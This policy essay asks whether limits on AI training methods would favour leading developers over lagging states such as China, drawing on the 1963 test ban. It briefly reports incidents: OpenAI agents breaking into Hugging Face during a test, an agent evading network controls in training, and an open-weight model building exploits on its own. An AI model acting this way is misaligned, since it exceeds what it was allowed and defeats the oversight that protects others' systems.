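OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Aidan Clark, an OpenAI researcher, described it as the company's largest training run and its first to use more than 100,000 chips for pre-training, according to *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026). The run took 90 to 120 days and cost an estimated $500 million to $1 billion at typical chip rental prices, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) ("OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with 100,000 GPUs"). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips, but his company sells them and he gave no date.

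Other developers seem to have scaled up too. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the largest pre-training runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 operations and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one of them. If this one person's estimate is right, those runs have reached the size that the old pattern predicted for GPT-5.

In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct measure of its progress in pre-training. The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it has not seen, before any post-training:

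perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ]

Here N is the number of word pieces in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gives every correct piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower one. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, perplexity differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. It began improving again with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead still. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, and pre-training then became important again.

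This series may be unreliable. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who studies how AI scales, suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. It also changed how it cuts text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer pieces are harder to guess, so scores from before and after may not be comparable. Outside tests suggest a smaller gain from the big run than OpenAI's own account does. Clark said that, judging by tests during pre-training, the step to Astra was larger than the step to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But on the general index in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Astra scored 166 in September, against 162 for Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

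OpenAI's spending is stronger evidence that developers have supplemented pre-training but have not outgrown it. The company already had the best post-training techniques it knew of, and it still paid for its largest pre-training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The developers' position in 2025 resembled that of the Soviet Union in 1963, which could do without more atmospheric tests for a while because of what it had just learned from them. The leaders could have given up pre-training with little loss for perhaps two years, but a cap signed then would have held them back much more by 2026.

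### What a cap on pre-training alone would do

A cap on pre-training is more like the 150-kiloton limit of 1974 than like the 1963 treaty, because everyone may still use the method up to a certain size. How the cap affects leaders and followers depends on where governments set it.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. If the forum estimate is right, the largest runs of 2026 used more than 400 times as much. A cap at 10^26 would force the leaders to cut their next runs to a thirteenth of that size, while a developer at DeepSeek's 2025 scale could still make its runs about thirty times larger. Such a cap would bind the leaders first, the reverse of what China complained about in 1963.

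But the leaders would presumably keep the models they had already trained above the cap, and no follower could legally train one like them. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and asks whether the larger model's compute should then count toward the smaller one's. A leader could therefore use an old model above the cap to train a series of strong small ones, each within it. The old model would help the leader roughly as the archive of 1,030 American nuclear tests helped weapon designers after 1996. Governments would also have to announce the cap in advance, which would give the leaders a reason to rush through bigger runs first, as the superpowers did with large tests before their 150-kiloton limit took effect.

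The leaders could make up for smaller runs in other ways. OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments rather than for training runs or serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the size of a single run would not limit this spending, and developers would use it to find better algorithms and post-training methods.

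Followers could use the same substitutes, as DeepSeek showed by publishing its own reasoning model in January 2025, but they would have fewer chips for them. A cap on pre-training alone would therefore set the leaders back more than the 1963 treaty set back the United States, but less than it seems to. It would also shift competition towards methods in which the leaders' computing power still gives them an advantage.

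### Inference-time compute as the substitute

Inference-time compute is the substitute that existing laws are most likely to miss. According to *Beyond Training*, every current threshold regime, including the European Union's AI Act, applies to training compute, and none imposes duties on inference. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that governance by training threshold would fail if developers improved their systems mainly by spending more compute when customers use them.

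Ord distinguishes this use of inference from another, in which a laboratory runs a model internally as part of a longer training programme. A company that spends more on each customer's question pays the extra cost every time, so the method suits a few valuable tasks better than mass use. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes one such task, in which a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a 2008 conjecture in quantum computing by its third day. A laboratory that uses inference to produce training data pays only once, because the next model keeps what it learns. That use would be a much better substitute for pre-training, and a cap on pre-training would not restrict it.

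Inference also favours developers with more chips. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity because chips and software became better suited to the work. A follower can buy or build some of this capacity, but the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. The later version of Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) adds that scaling inference for customers would somewhat lower the importance of models that anyone can download, since these are less useful to people who cannot afford to run them well.

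### A cap that also counts post-training

Counting post-training closes the easiest way around a pre-training cap. Leaders and followers both depend on post-training. OpenAI used it to make GPT-5 better than a larger model, and DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into its reasoning model, R1. A cap on pre-training and post-training combined would leave neither company a complete substitute, so China's charge against the test ban would be hard to sustain against such a cap.

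A cap on compute would still leave developers free to improve their algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could do with 10^25 operations what had taken 2.7 × 10^26 three years earlier. A fixed cap therefore loosens over time, and it loosens soonest for whoever finds the improvements or hears of them first. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, made a similar point, speaking for himself, when he welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures. He thought perplexity a much better guide than compute, because a large part of the recent speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

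Leaders probably have an advantage in finding new algorithms because they can run more experiments. But algorithms spread more easily than chips, through publications, job moves and released models, so followers could keep up with this substitute better than with inference.

### A ban on distilling rivals' models

Some developers practice distillation, training their models on answers they collect from a rival's system, usually against the rival's terms of use. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had some evidence that DeepSeek had used its models to do this. In October 2026 *AI #192*, an issue of the newsletter thezvi, reported fraudulent distillation on a massive scale and a flaw in OpenAI's programming interface that had since been fixed. The accusation against DeepSeek comes from a competitor. The followers plausibly depend on distillation, but nobody has shown publicly how much of any Chinese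 model's ability came from it.

The leading developers could give up distilling rivals' models. They distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, which a ban on copying rivals would still allow, and their own best models are as good to distil from as any. Followers could not give it up easily, because they have no model of that quality to distil from unless someone publishes one.

This ban fits China's complaint better than a cap on pre-training does. However, the United States gave up a method it had used to build its own weapons, while the leading AI companies would give up one they hardly ever needed, so they have not really outgrown it. A ban could still be fair, since a company that has paid for research has some claim to stop others from taking the results, but governments should not present it as a sacrifice shared by all.

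### A ban on releasing weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, change it and remove its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models, though OpenAI released the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss-120B, in 2025. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI industry as heavily open-weight. Chinese firms release their models to win users and developers abroad, and many smaller firms and universities elsewhere build on them because they cannot afford to pre-train their own.

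The leaders would give up almost nothing under a ban, because they already sell access to their models instead of releasing them. Followers would lose a way of competing and, in many countries, the only strong models they fully control. A Chinese firm could switch to selling access, but it would need chips to serve its customers and would have to persuade foreigners to send it their data.

The case for such a ban is stronger than the case for a distillation ban. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six or seven months, according to Epoch AI. In a controlled test, its researchers had one open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, attack six versions of the Firefox browser. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working exploits on its own, for about $1,000 each, by studying security patches that had not yet reached users. The developer of a closed model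 can cut off a customer who tries this, but nobody can recall released weights.

The three powers lost little by giving up atmospheric tests in 1963, and fallout was still a good reason to end them. A ban on releasing weights would likewise be convenient for the leaders and give everyone else real protection. It would look worse combined with a ban on distillation, because followers could then learn neither from released weights nor by distilling the leaders' models.

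### A limit on automated AI research

Leading developers increasingly depend on AI systems to develop the next ones. Clark said that earlier models played a major part in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Companies do not usually double their use of something they are about to give up, though the figure measures spending rather than results, and researchers may waste some of it.

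A limit on this work would bind the leaders most. They could go back to having people write the code and run the experiments, as they did until recently, but would lose the speed they are now gaining. Followers also use coding agents, including open-weight ones, but their agents are somewhat weaker and they have fewer chips to run them on. A follower that still relies mainly on human researchers would lose less.

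A limit on automated research could hold the leaders back a great deal in 2026 but rather little a few years later. Suppose a leader used automated research for two years, found far better training methods and then agreed to stop. It would keep the methods, and the followers would have to find them without automation.

### Which limits fit China's complaint

The ratings describe the end of 2026. The last column shows which side would lose more by joining, not counting any safety it would gain from the limit.

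| Limit | Could the leaders replace the method? | Could the followers? | Who would lose more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on pre-training compute alone | Partly, with post-training, inference and older models; more easily in 2025 | Partly, with fewer chips and no such older models | Leaders at first; followers later if old models stay in use |
| Cap that also counts post-training | Only in part, with algorithms and inference | Only in part, with less compute for inference | Leaders, unless they keep far better old models |
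| Ban on distilling rivals' models | Yes, with their own models | Not easily, except with released models | Followers |
| Ban on releasing weights | Yes, by selling access | Some Chinese firms could; users who build on released models could not | Followers |
| Limit on automated AI research | Only with slower human work | Mostly, since they rely on it less | Leaders, if it comes early |

Several independent signs support the pre-training row, but the evidence for the distillation row is little more than the leading developers' own complaints.

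### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025. They believe superintelligence, an AI much better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. The treaty would start with the United States and China and stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations, counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play as training. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. It also bans post-training existing models with more than 10^23 operations. Before reasoning models, post-training used about one per cent as much compute as pre-training. At that proportion, the limit would allow post-training for models pre-trained with up to 10^25 operations. For a model pre-trained with 1.3 × 10^27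 operations, even that older proportion would be 130 times the limit.

The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient or general models more capable, because otherwise a developer could keep improving its models within the compute cap. Approved runs could use only listed techniques, and the draft counts generating training data as a technique. The research restrictions would also cover better AI chips and methods of training across scattered computers.

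A treaty like this would require the leaders to stop what they are doing now. Their largest runs, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, would be 1,300 times the limit. DeepSeek-V3 would be about three times the limit, so the stronger followers would also have to cut back, though much less. The plan's listed costs include the loss of the American lead in AI. McNamara, by contrast, told the Senate that the test ban would prolong American superiority.

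Even so, followers could object to parts of the draft. Everyone could keep running existing models, and by the middle of 2025 between 50 and 100 of them were already above the new limit. The draft allows this partly because the weights of many of these models are public and can't be taken back. But the best models are not public, so the leaders would keep systems that nobody else could legally build, as the nuclear powers kept their weapons in 1963. The leaders would also hold most of the chips needed to run these systems.

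The draft gives Washington and Beijing special powers too. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and either country could refuse. The version of this article on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same limits, but an international agency would review the runs, and a run could go ahead if the agency failed to reply or extend its review within 30 days. A French or Indian developer would probably prefer that version. The draft would give China a share in a monopoly, though China complained of one in 1963.

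The largest gap in the draft is inference. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much. If that changed, they wrote, governments would need to control inference too, with more intrusive measures. The leading developers have since come to rely more on coding agents. The draft would forbid the most dangerous research whether people or AI systems did it, but inspectors would find it harder to tell forbidden research from ordinary use of a model than to spot a large training run. If governments signed the draft now, running the 2026 models already in use would be the activity most like underground testing after 1963.

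### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers have recently paused methods they still use, whereas the leaders of 1963 are accused of banning only what they no longer needed. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models on 14 August 2026 and resumed it on 28 August, according to the timeline in *GPT 6*, a commentator's page on the model. Pre-training had ended around July, so the pause interrupted the stage that had contributed most to OpenAI's progress since 2023. A headline linked from 吕 (2026), *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* ("After training on more than 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges"), described the pause as an emergency stop made because models had advanced faster than the safety systems around them. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

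On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent evaded network controls during a training run, OpenAI also paused other training, testing and tool-using inference for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported that month.

These pauses show that the companies still needed reinforcement learning, since they went back to it. They show less about what the companies would accept in a treaty, because two weeks is short compared with a pre-training run of three or four months. Each company also chose its own terms, could end the pause when it liked, and was reacting to accidents that had embarrassed it. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 lasted nearly three years but collapsed once one side wanted to test again.

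### Proposals to slow the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he asked for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. In December thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had written a second part, which sets out five elements he thinks AI legislation should contain and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own.

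Amodei wants to slow the methods that companies are using now. Anthropic would have to give something up, so his proposal does not fit the charge that leaders ban only what they have outgrown. It is open to a different charge, which French diplomats made in 1963 when they said the test ban would "crystallise" the superpowers' armaments. A leading company that persuades everyone to slow down together keeps its lead. Anthropic led that autumn, when its Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. But a uniform slowdown would keep the gap the same rather than widen it, so a follower would lose less than China would have lost by signing the test ban.

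OpenAI's proposal is narrower. Pachocki suggested perplexity as a common measure for shared safety standards, and Altman hoped that the industry would agree on common limits. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that the company called on other developers to publish their figures. A limit on perplexity would close one loophole in a compute cap, because a developer that found a better pre-training algorithm would reach the limit sooner. But it would cover only pre-training, which thezvi thinks is at most half of what matters, and leave post-training and inference unrestricted. Companies also split text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare.

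Much would depend on where companies set the limit. If they set it at the level of GPT-6.2, OpenAI would have finished its largest improvement in pre-training just before the ban, much as the Soviet Union had finished its largest atmospheric tests. But OpenAI would still lose something significant, because it would have to give up its next model, which is already better by this measure. If they set the limit just above that next model, OpenAI would lose nothing at first, and the proposal would deserve more of the suspicion that the Chinese government had of the test ban.

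## Would lagging AI states accept such limits, and where does the comparison fail?

Washington has not asked Beijing to accept a limit on any AI method, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Any prediction of China's answer therefore has to rest on what its officials say about AI and what its government did in 1963.

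### What China asks for

In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, opened an AI conference in Shanghai with a global action plan and a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organisation. His warning that AI could become a game reserved for a few countries and companies resembles Beijing's 1963 complaint about nuclear monopoly.

Chinese officials have since kept to similar themes. On 28 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether talks with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide, a foreign ministry spokesman replied that China wanted the United Nations as the main channel and a "fair and equitable" system, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). On 2 December another spokesperson said that Beijing promotes open-source innovation and access to technology, according to Anews' *China vows deeper global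 economic integration, common development* (2026).

In 1963 China wanted to stay free to use a testing method that the leaders were giving up, whereas in 2026 it complains mostly that the leaders will not sell it the technology they have. On 16 November the US Commerce Department acted to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. The Chinese commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

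A government with these positions would almost certainly reject a ban on releasing model weights or on distilling rivals' models. Chinese firms rely on both practices, and a ban on releasing weights would also contradict Beijing's official support for open-source technology. Its response to a cap on training compute is harder to predict, since a high cap would stop American firms long before Chinese ones.

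European countries might also object to being left out of the negotiations. In November the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement in favour of international rules for military AI and a role for the United Nations. The Egyptian news site Elbalad, citing the South China Morning Post, quotes a Beijing economist who said that Europe lacks the capital, staff and energy to build the most advanced systems but does not want others to settle the rules without it. De Gaulle had a similar grievance in 1963. If Washington and Beijing wrote an AI treaty together, France and its neighbours would have no part in drafting it.

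### The dialogue since September

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. It also announced a channel for reporting serious incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day but called the technology AI, as the two texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

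Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A day later Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

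None of this limits how anyone trains or runs a model. The incident channel resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963 more than the test ban they signed that August. The hotline did not require either side to give up anything it wanted to keep, so nobody had much reason to ask who gained more from it.

### Does China want limits in order to slow the leader?

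In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (July 2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that China has a "strong preference" for international controls on AI. Dodge is at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist and founder of semiconductor companies. They say China intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will make American companies obey. China also knows that it is behind in AI models and chips, they add, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

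Dodge and Hochberg quote no Chinese official in support of either motive. Their evidence is China's conduct in trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. In a section that they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, they describe the 2025 action plan as a bid to spread technology to China and delay the leader. The same section summarizes the plan's proposals as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks. A government that mainly wanted to slow American companies would more naturally have asked for a cap on training.

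China's refusal to sign the 1963 treaty is only weak evidence against the argument that a lagging state would sign and cheat. China was much further behind in nuclear weapons then than it is in AI now, yet it rejected a treaty that would have bound the leaders. But it could hardly have hidden an atmospheric test, so it may act differently under a treaty it could break in secret.

The rest of the record better supports Dodge and Hochberg. China rejected the limit that would have hurt it most, proposed a disarmament plan that would have required the United States to give up far more, and signed a full ban in 1996, once it could do without further tests. This matches a more modest claim they make near the end, that China will join a framework only if its leaders expect a comparative advantage. McNamara's testimony suggests that American officials reasoned much the same way.

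Dodge and Hochberg treat all limits as favourable to China, though a ban on distillation would hurt it. They prefer that the United States unilaterally deny China chips, cloud services, software and skilled people. That would not require China's agreement, but it would also leave American developers unrestrained.

### What could take the place of Kennedy's offer?

Kennedy hinted that he might give France something that would make its atmospheric tests unnecessary. Washington could offer a state lagging in AI access to the leaders' models, shared safety methods, or computing power.

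**Access to models** would replace part of what a follower lost if governments banned the release of weights. A university in Brazil that could no longer download a strong model could still pay to use one. But the supplier or the American government could cut the university off. Dodge and Hochberg recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, and the company withdrew them from public release. A state that wants its own AI for the reasons de Gaulle wanted a bomb would not accept that dependence. Customers could also train their own models on the answers they received, so offering access to compensate for a ban on distillation would make that ban easier to break.

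Of the three, **shared safety methods** are the only ones Washington has said it expects to exchange with China. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This offer concedes little because it does not do much to help a rival catch up, so it would not make up for accepting limits. A follower that trades a way of building stronger models for a way of testing them loses capability, though it may have fewer accidents. Shared testing would help if each side already wanted an agreement but feared the other's mistakes.

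Computing power would be worth the most to China, but American policy is moving away from supplying it. Nvidia's H200 is the best chip that Chinese firms may buy under licence, and Bessent said they have ordered few while they try to build their own. A buyer that expects the seller to change its mind will discount even a generous offer. Trump suggested in November that the United States could sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips once they were no longer the best, in two or three years, by which time the leaders would have outgrown them.

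An offer of chips might work better if the chips were poorly suited to large training runs. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, described one way to do this in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while groups of chips running a finished model exchange very little. If engineers restricted the connections between groups of, say, 64 chips, the owner could still run models but could train large ones only very inefficiently. A follower could then have the everyday benefits of AI without the means to build the most advanced systems, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised reactors to states that gave up bombs. Scher warns that this research is at an early stage and that better methods of training across scattered chips could defeat the restriction. The follower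 would also remain free to run models on a large scale.

### Which of Ball's objections would apply again?

George Ball's strongest objection to helping France was that he did not want it to have an effective nuclear force. His successors would have more reason to object in the case of AI, because helping a rival would spread the capability that worries them. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks. An official with that view seems unlikely to approve sharing training methods with a rival.

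Ball also feared the reaction of countries that got nothing, West Germany above all. Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil now need American licences for chips. If Washington sold the same chips to China in return for its signature, they could fairly conclude that difficult countries get better terms than friendly ones. India, which has fought a war with China, would resent the sale as West Germany might have resented help for France. Poorer countries would again see powerful countries sharing with each other, and the Chinese foreign ministry could easily exploit this in its appeals to the United Nations, unless China itself had taken the deal.

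His dislike of vague offers is already relevant to military AI. One side has described an unwritten promise on television, but neither side has defined it, so it could go wrong in the same way.

Two of Ball's arguments do not carry over to AI. He expected the world to blame France for testing because its neighbours could measure the fallout, but training a forbidden model produces no fallout to measure. He also thought the treaty could survive French tests, and it did. An American government is unlikely to hold its own companies back for long while Chinese ones carry on, so China, the main follower in AI, would have to join from the start.

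This gives China more to bargain with than France had, but it also removes the chance of a free ride. In the earlier worked example, a follower that could enjoy the leaders' restraint without signing needed a substitute worth more than 19. If the leaders will stop only when the follower does, refusing brings it nothing. With the same benefit of 4, tests worth 20 and a substitute worth s, it signs when

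4 − (20 − s) > 0, which means s > 16.

The numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect is general. A follower whose signature is necessary should settle for a smaller offer, provided it believes the leaders would walk away. But it may also hold out for more because the leaders need its signature.

### Harm from the method or from the capability

The 1963 treaty reduced fallout even though the superpowers tested more than before, but most of the AI risks that governments discuss do not come from one method. If a model can break into computer systems, it hardly matters to the victim whether the developer built that ability through pre-training, post-training or long hours of inference. A cap on pre-training could therefore leave the risk unchanged if leading developers evaded it with other methods. The 1963 treaty was worth having even if China's charge was true, but if the same were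 true of a pre-training cap, the cap might do little good.

Some AI risks do come from the method, and limits on those methods are the closest AI equivalent to a ban on fallout. A ban on releasing weights, for example, would prevent a harm that selling access does not cause. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them that way, so rules on how companies train and test would address that danger directly.

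Another difference, Scher points out, is that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a superintelligence that its makers could not control would threaten them along with everyone else. If governments believed this, lagging states would gain from a limit however much the leaders had already learned, and it would matter less whether the leaders were giving up only what they no longer needed. Governments mostly do not believe it yet. Trump has called the technology "almost completely good". Chinese officials speak of risks but also of growth and exports. The money at stake is also large. Scher guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times the size of the market for CFCs, the chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in 1987 to protect the ozone layer.

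### Substitutes that change within months

In August 1963 American officials knew what underground testing could and could not do because they had run about 110 underground tests. The Joint Chiefs could list what the United States would lose under a ban, and most of their list was still accurate decades later. No AI negotiator could write such a list with the same confidence. In 2025 some developers looked able to manage without larger pre-training runs, but by 2026 they were paying for the largest ever.

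Both sides would find it harder to know what they were giving up. A Chinese government might accept a limit that looked even-handed and find a year later that American firms had a substitute it lacked, or the reverse. This uncertainty could make lagging states more suspicious than in 1963. It could also make agreement easier, since a state that cannot tell whom a rule will favour has less reason to fight over its terms. A limit that expires after a year or two unless the parties renew it would suit these conditions better than a treaty of unlimited duration like the 1963 one.

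### Methods that firms own

Governments owned the weapons and ran the laboratories in 1963, but companies now build the most advanced AI, as Scher notes. Kennedy could offer France American test data because his government held it. An American president who wanted to offer China a training method would have to get it from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These companies would expect payment or a legal order, and they compete with the Chinese firms that would receive the method.

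The companies also know more about their methods than the governments do. The Joint Chiefs worked for McNamara, and when they told him what the United States would lose under a ban, he could check their claims with the weapons laboratories. A government that wants to know whether its companies can do without a method has to ask the companies, which benefit if it limits what their rivals need but not their own substitutes.

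AI also has leaders and followers within each country. A ban on releasing model weights would hurt an American start-up that builds on them just as it would a Chinese or Indian one, while a Chinese firm with plenty of chips might benefit from rules that hurt its smaller competitors. No French company lobbied Congress over the test ban in 1963, but some of the strongest resistance to an AI limit that favours the leading countries could come from within those countries.

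### What inspectors could see

The choice of method may depend more on what inspectors can check than on anyone's motives. Daley proposes monitoring rather than a cap, as a way to reduce surprise. The United States and China would each declare every training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. Large runs suit monitoring because they need thousands of chips, power and cooling in one place, and can leave evidence before the model is finished. By Scher's comparison, one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses about as much as a fair-sized town.

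Other ways to make a model more capable are much harder to detect. Inference runs on the same machines as ordinary commercial services, and a better algorithm may be a few lines of code. Daley therefore calls training compute a workable target for monitoring for now, but not a permanent measure of capability. Scher, who wants to ban the research as well, admits that verifying such a ban looks hard and calls this one of the plan's weak points.

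Negotiators who want a limit they can check will tend to restrict large training runs and leave inference and algorithms alone. Daley does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his account. The 1963 treaty similarly left out underground tests because they were hard to verify. If the leading states are better at whatever inspectors cannot see, an AI treaty will favour them even if nobody intended it to, and lagging states will have no way to be sure that the advantage was unintended.

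Detection also has to come sooner than it did in 1963. Discovering an atmospheric test afterwards was enough then, because one illegal explosion gave the tester only some more data. A forbidden training run gives the developer the finished model, which it can copy within hours. Daley therefore wants continuous records from the chips and quick inspections.

An inspector who checks a data centre for compliance may also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its shortages are and which sites do military work. If the inspected government responds by restricting access, its rival becomes less certain that the limits are being kept, the rival government's domestic opponents demand stricter checks, and those checks bring back the fear of spying. Daley thinks careful design can slow this cycle but not end it. He suggests that the two countries' experts test monitoring methods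 together before either government takes a position, as seismologists did for two decades before the full test ban.

He also suggests that a country that expects to fall behind may welcome monitoring because it would give warning, while a leading country that expects a decisive advantage may not. But Khrushchev refused inspectors partly because they would have seen how weak the Soviet Union was. Bessent says the Chinese are probably "many years behind" in chips, and if he is right, Beijing may not want foreigners counting how many it has.

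Governments could limit chips instead of choosing which methods to limit, since pre-training, post-training and inference all need chips. Scher believes, though he calls it speculative, that about three factories make the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips. If so, inspectors could count new ones as they left. Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet they want export controls strict enough to cover chips that buyers already have. Those controls would require much of the same counting, although refusing a sale is easier than measuring what a rival does with its own machines.

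A ceiling on chips would constrain the United States most, since it has by far the most chips, and it would be harder to get around than a cap on one stage of training. In the 1950s, Moscow rejected a Western proposal to stop making bomb material, partly because the West already had a larger stockpile. China could make the same objection to a ceiling that let each country keep the chips it had.
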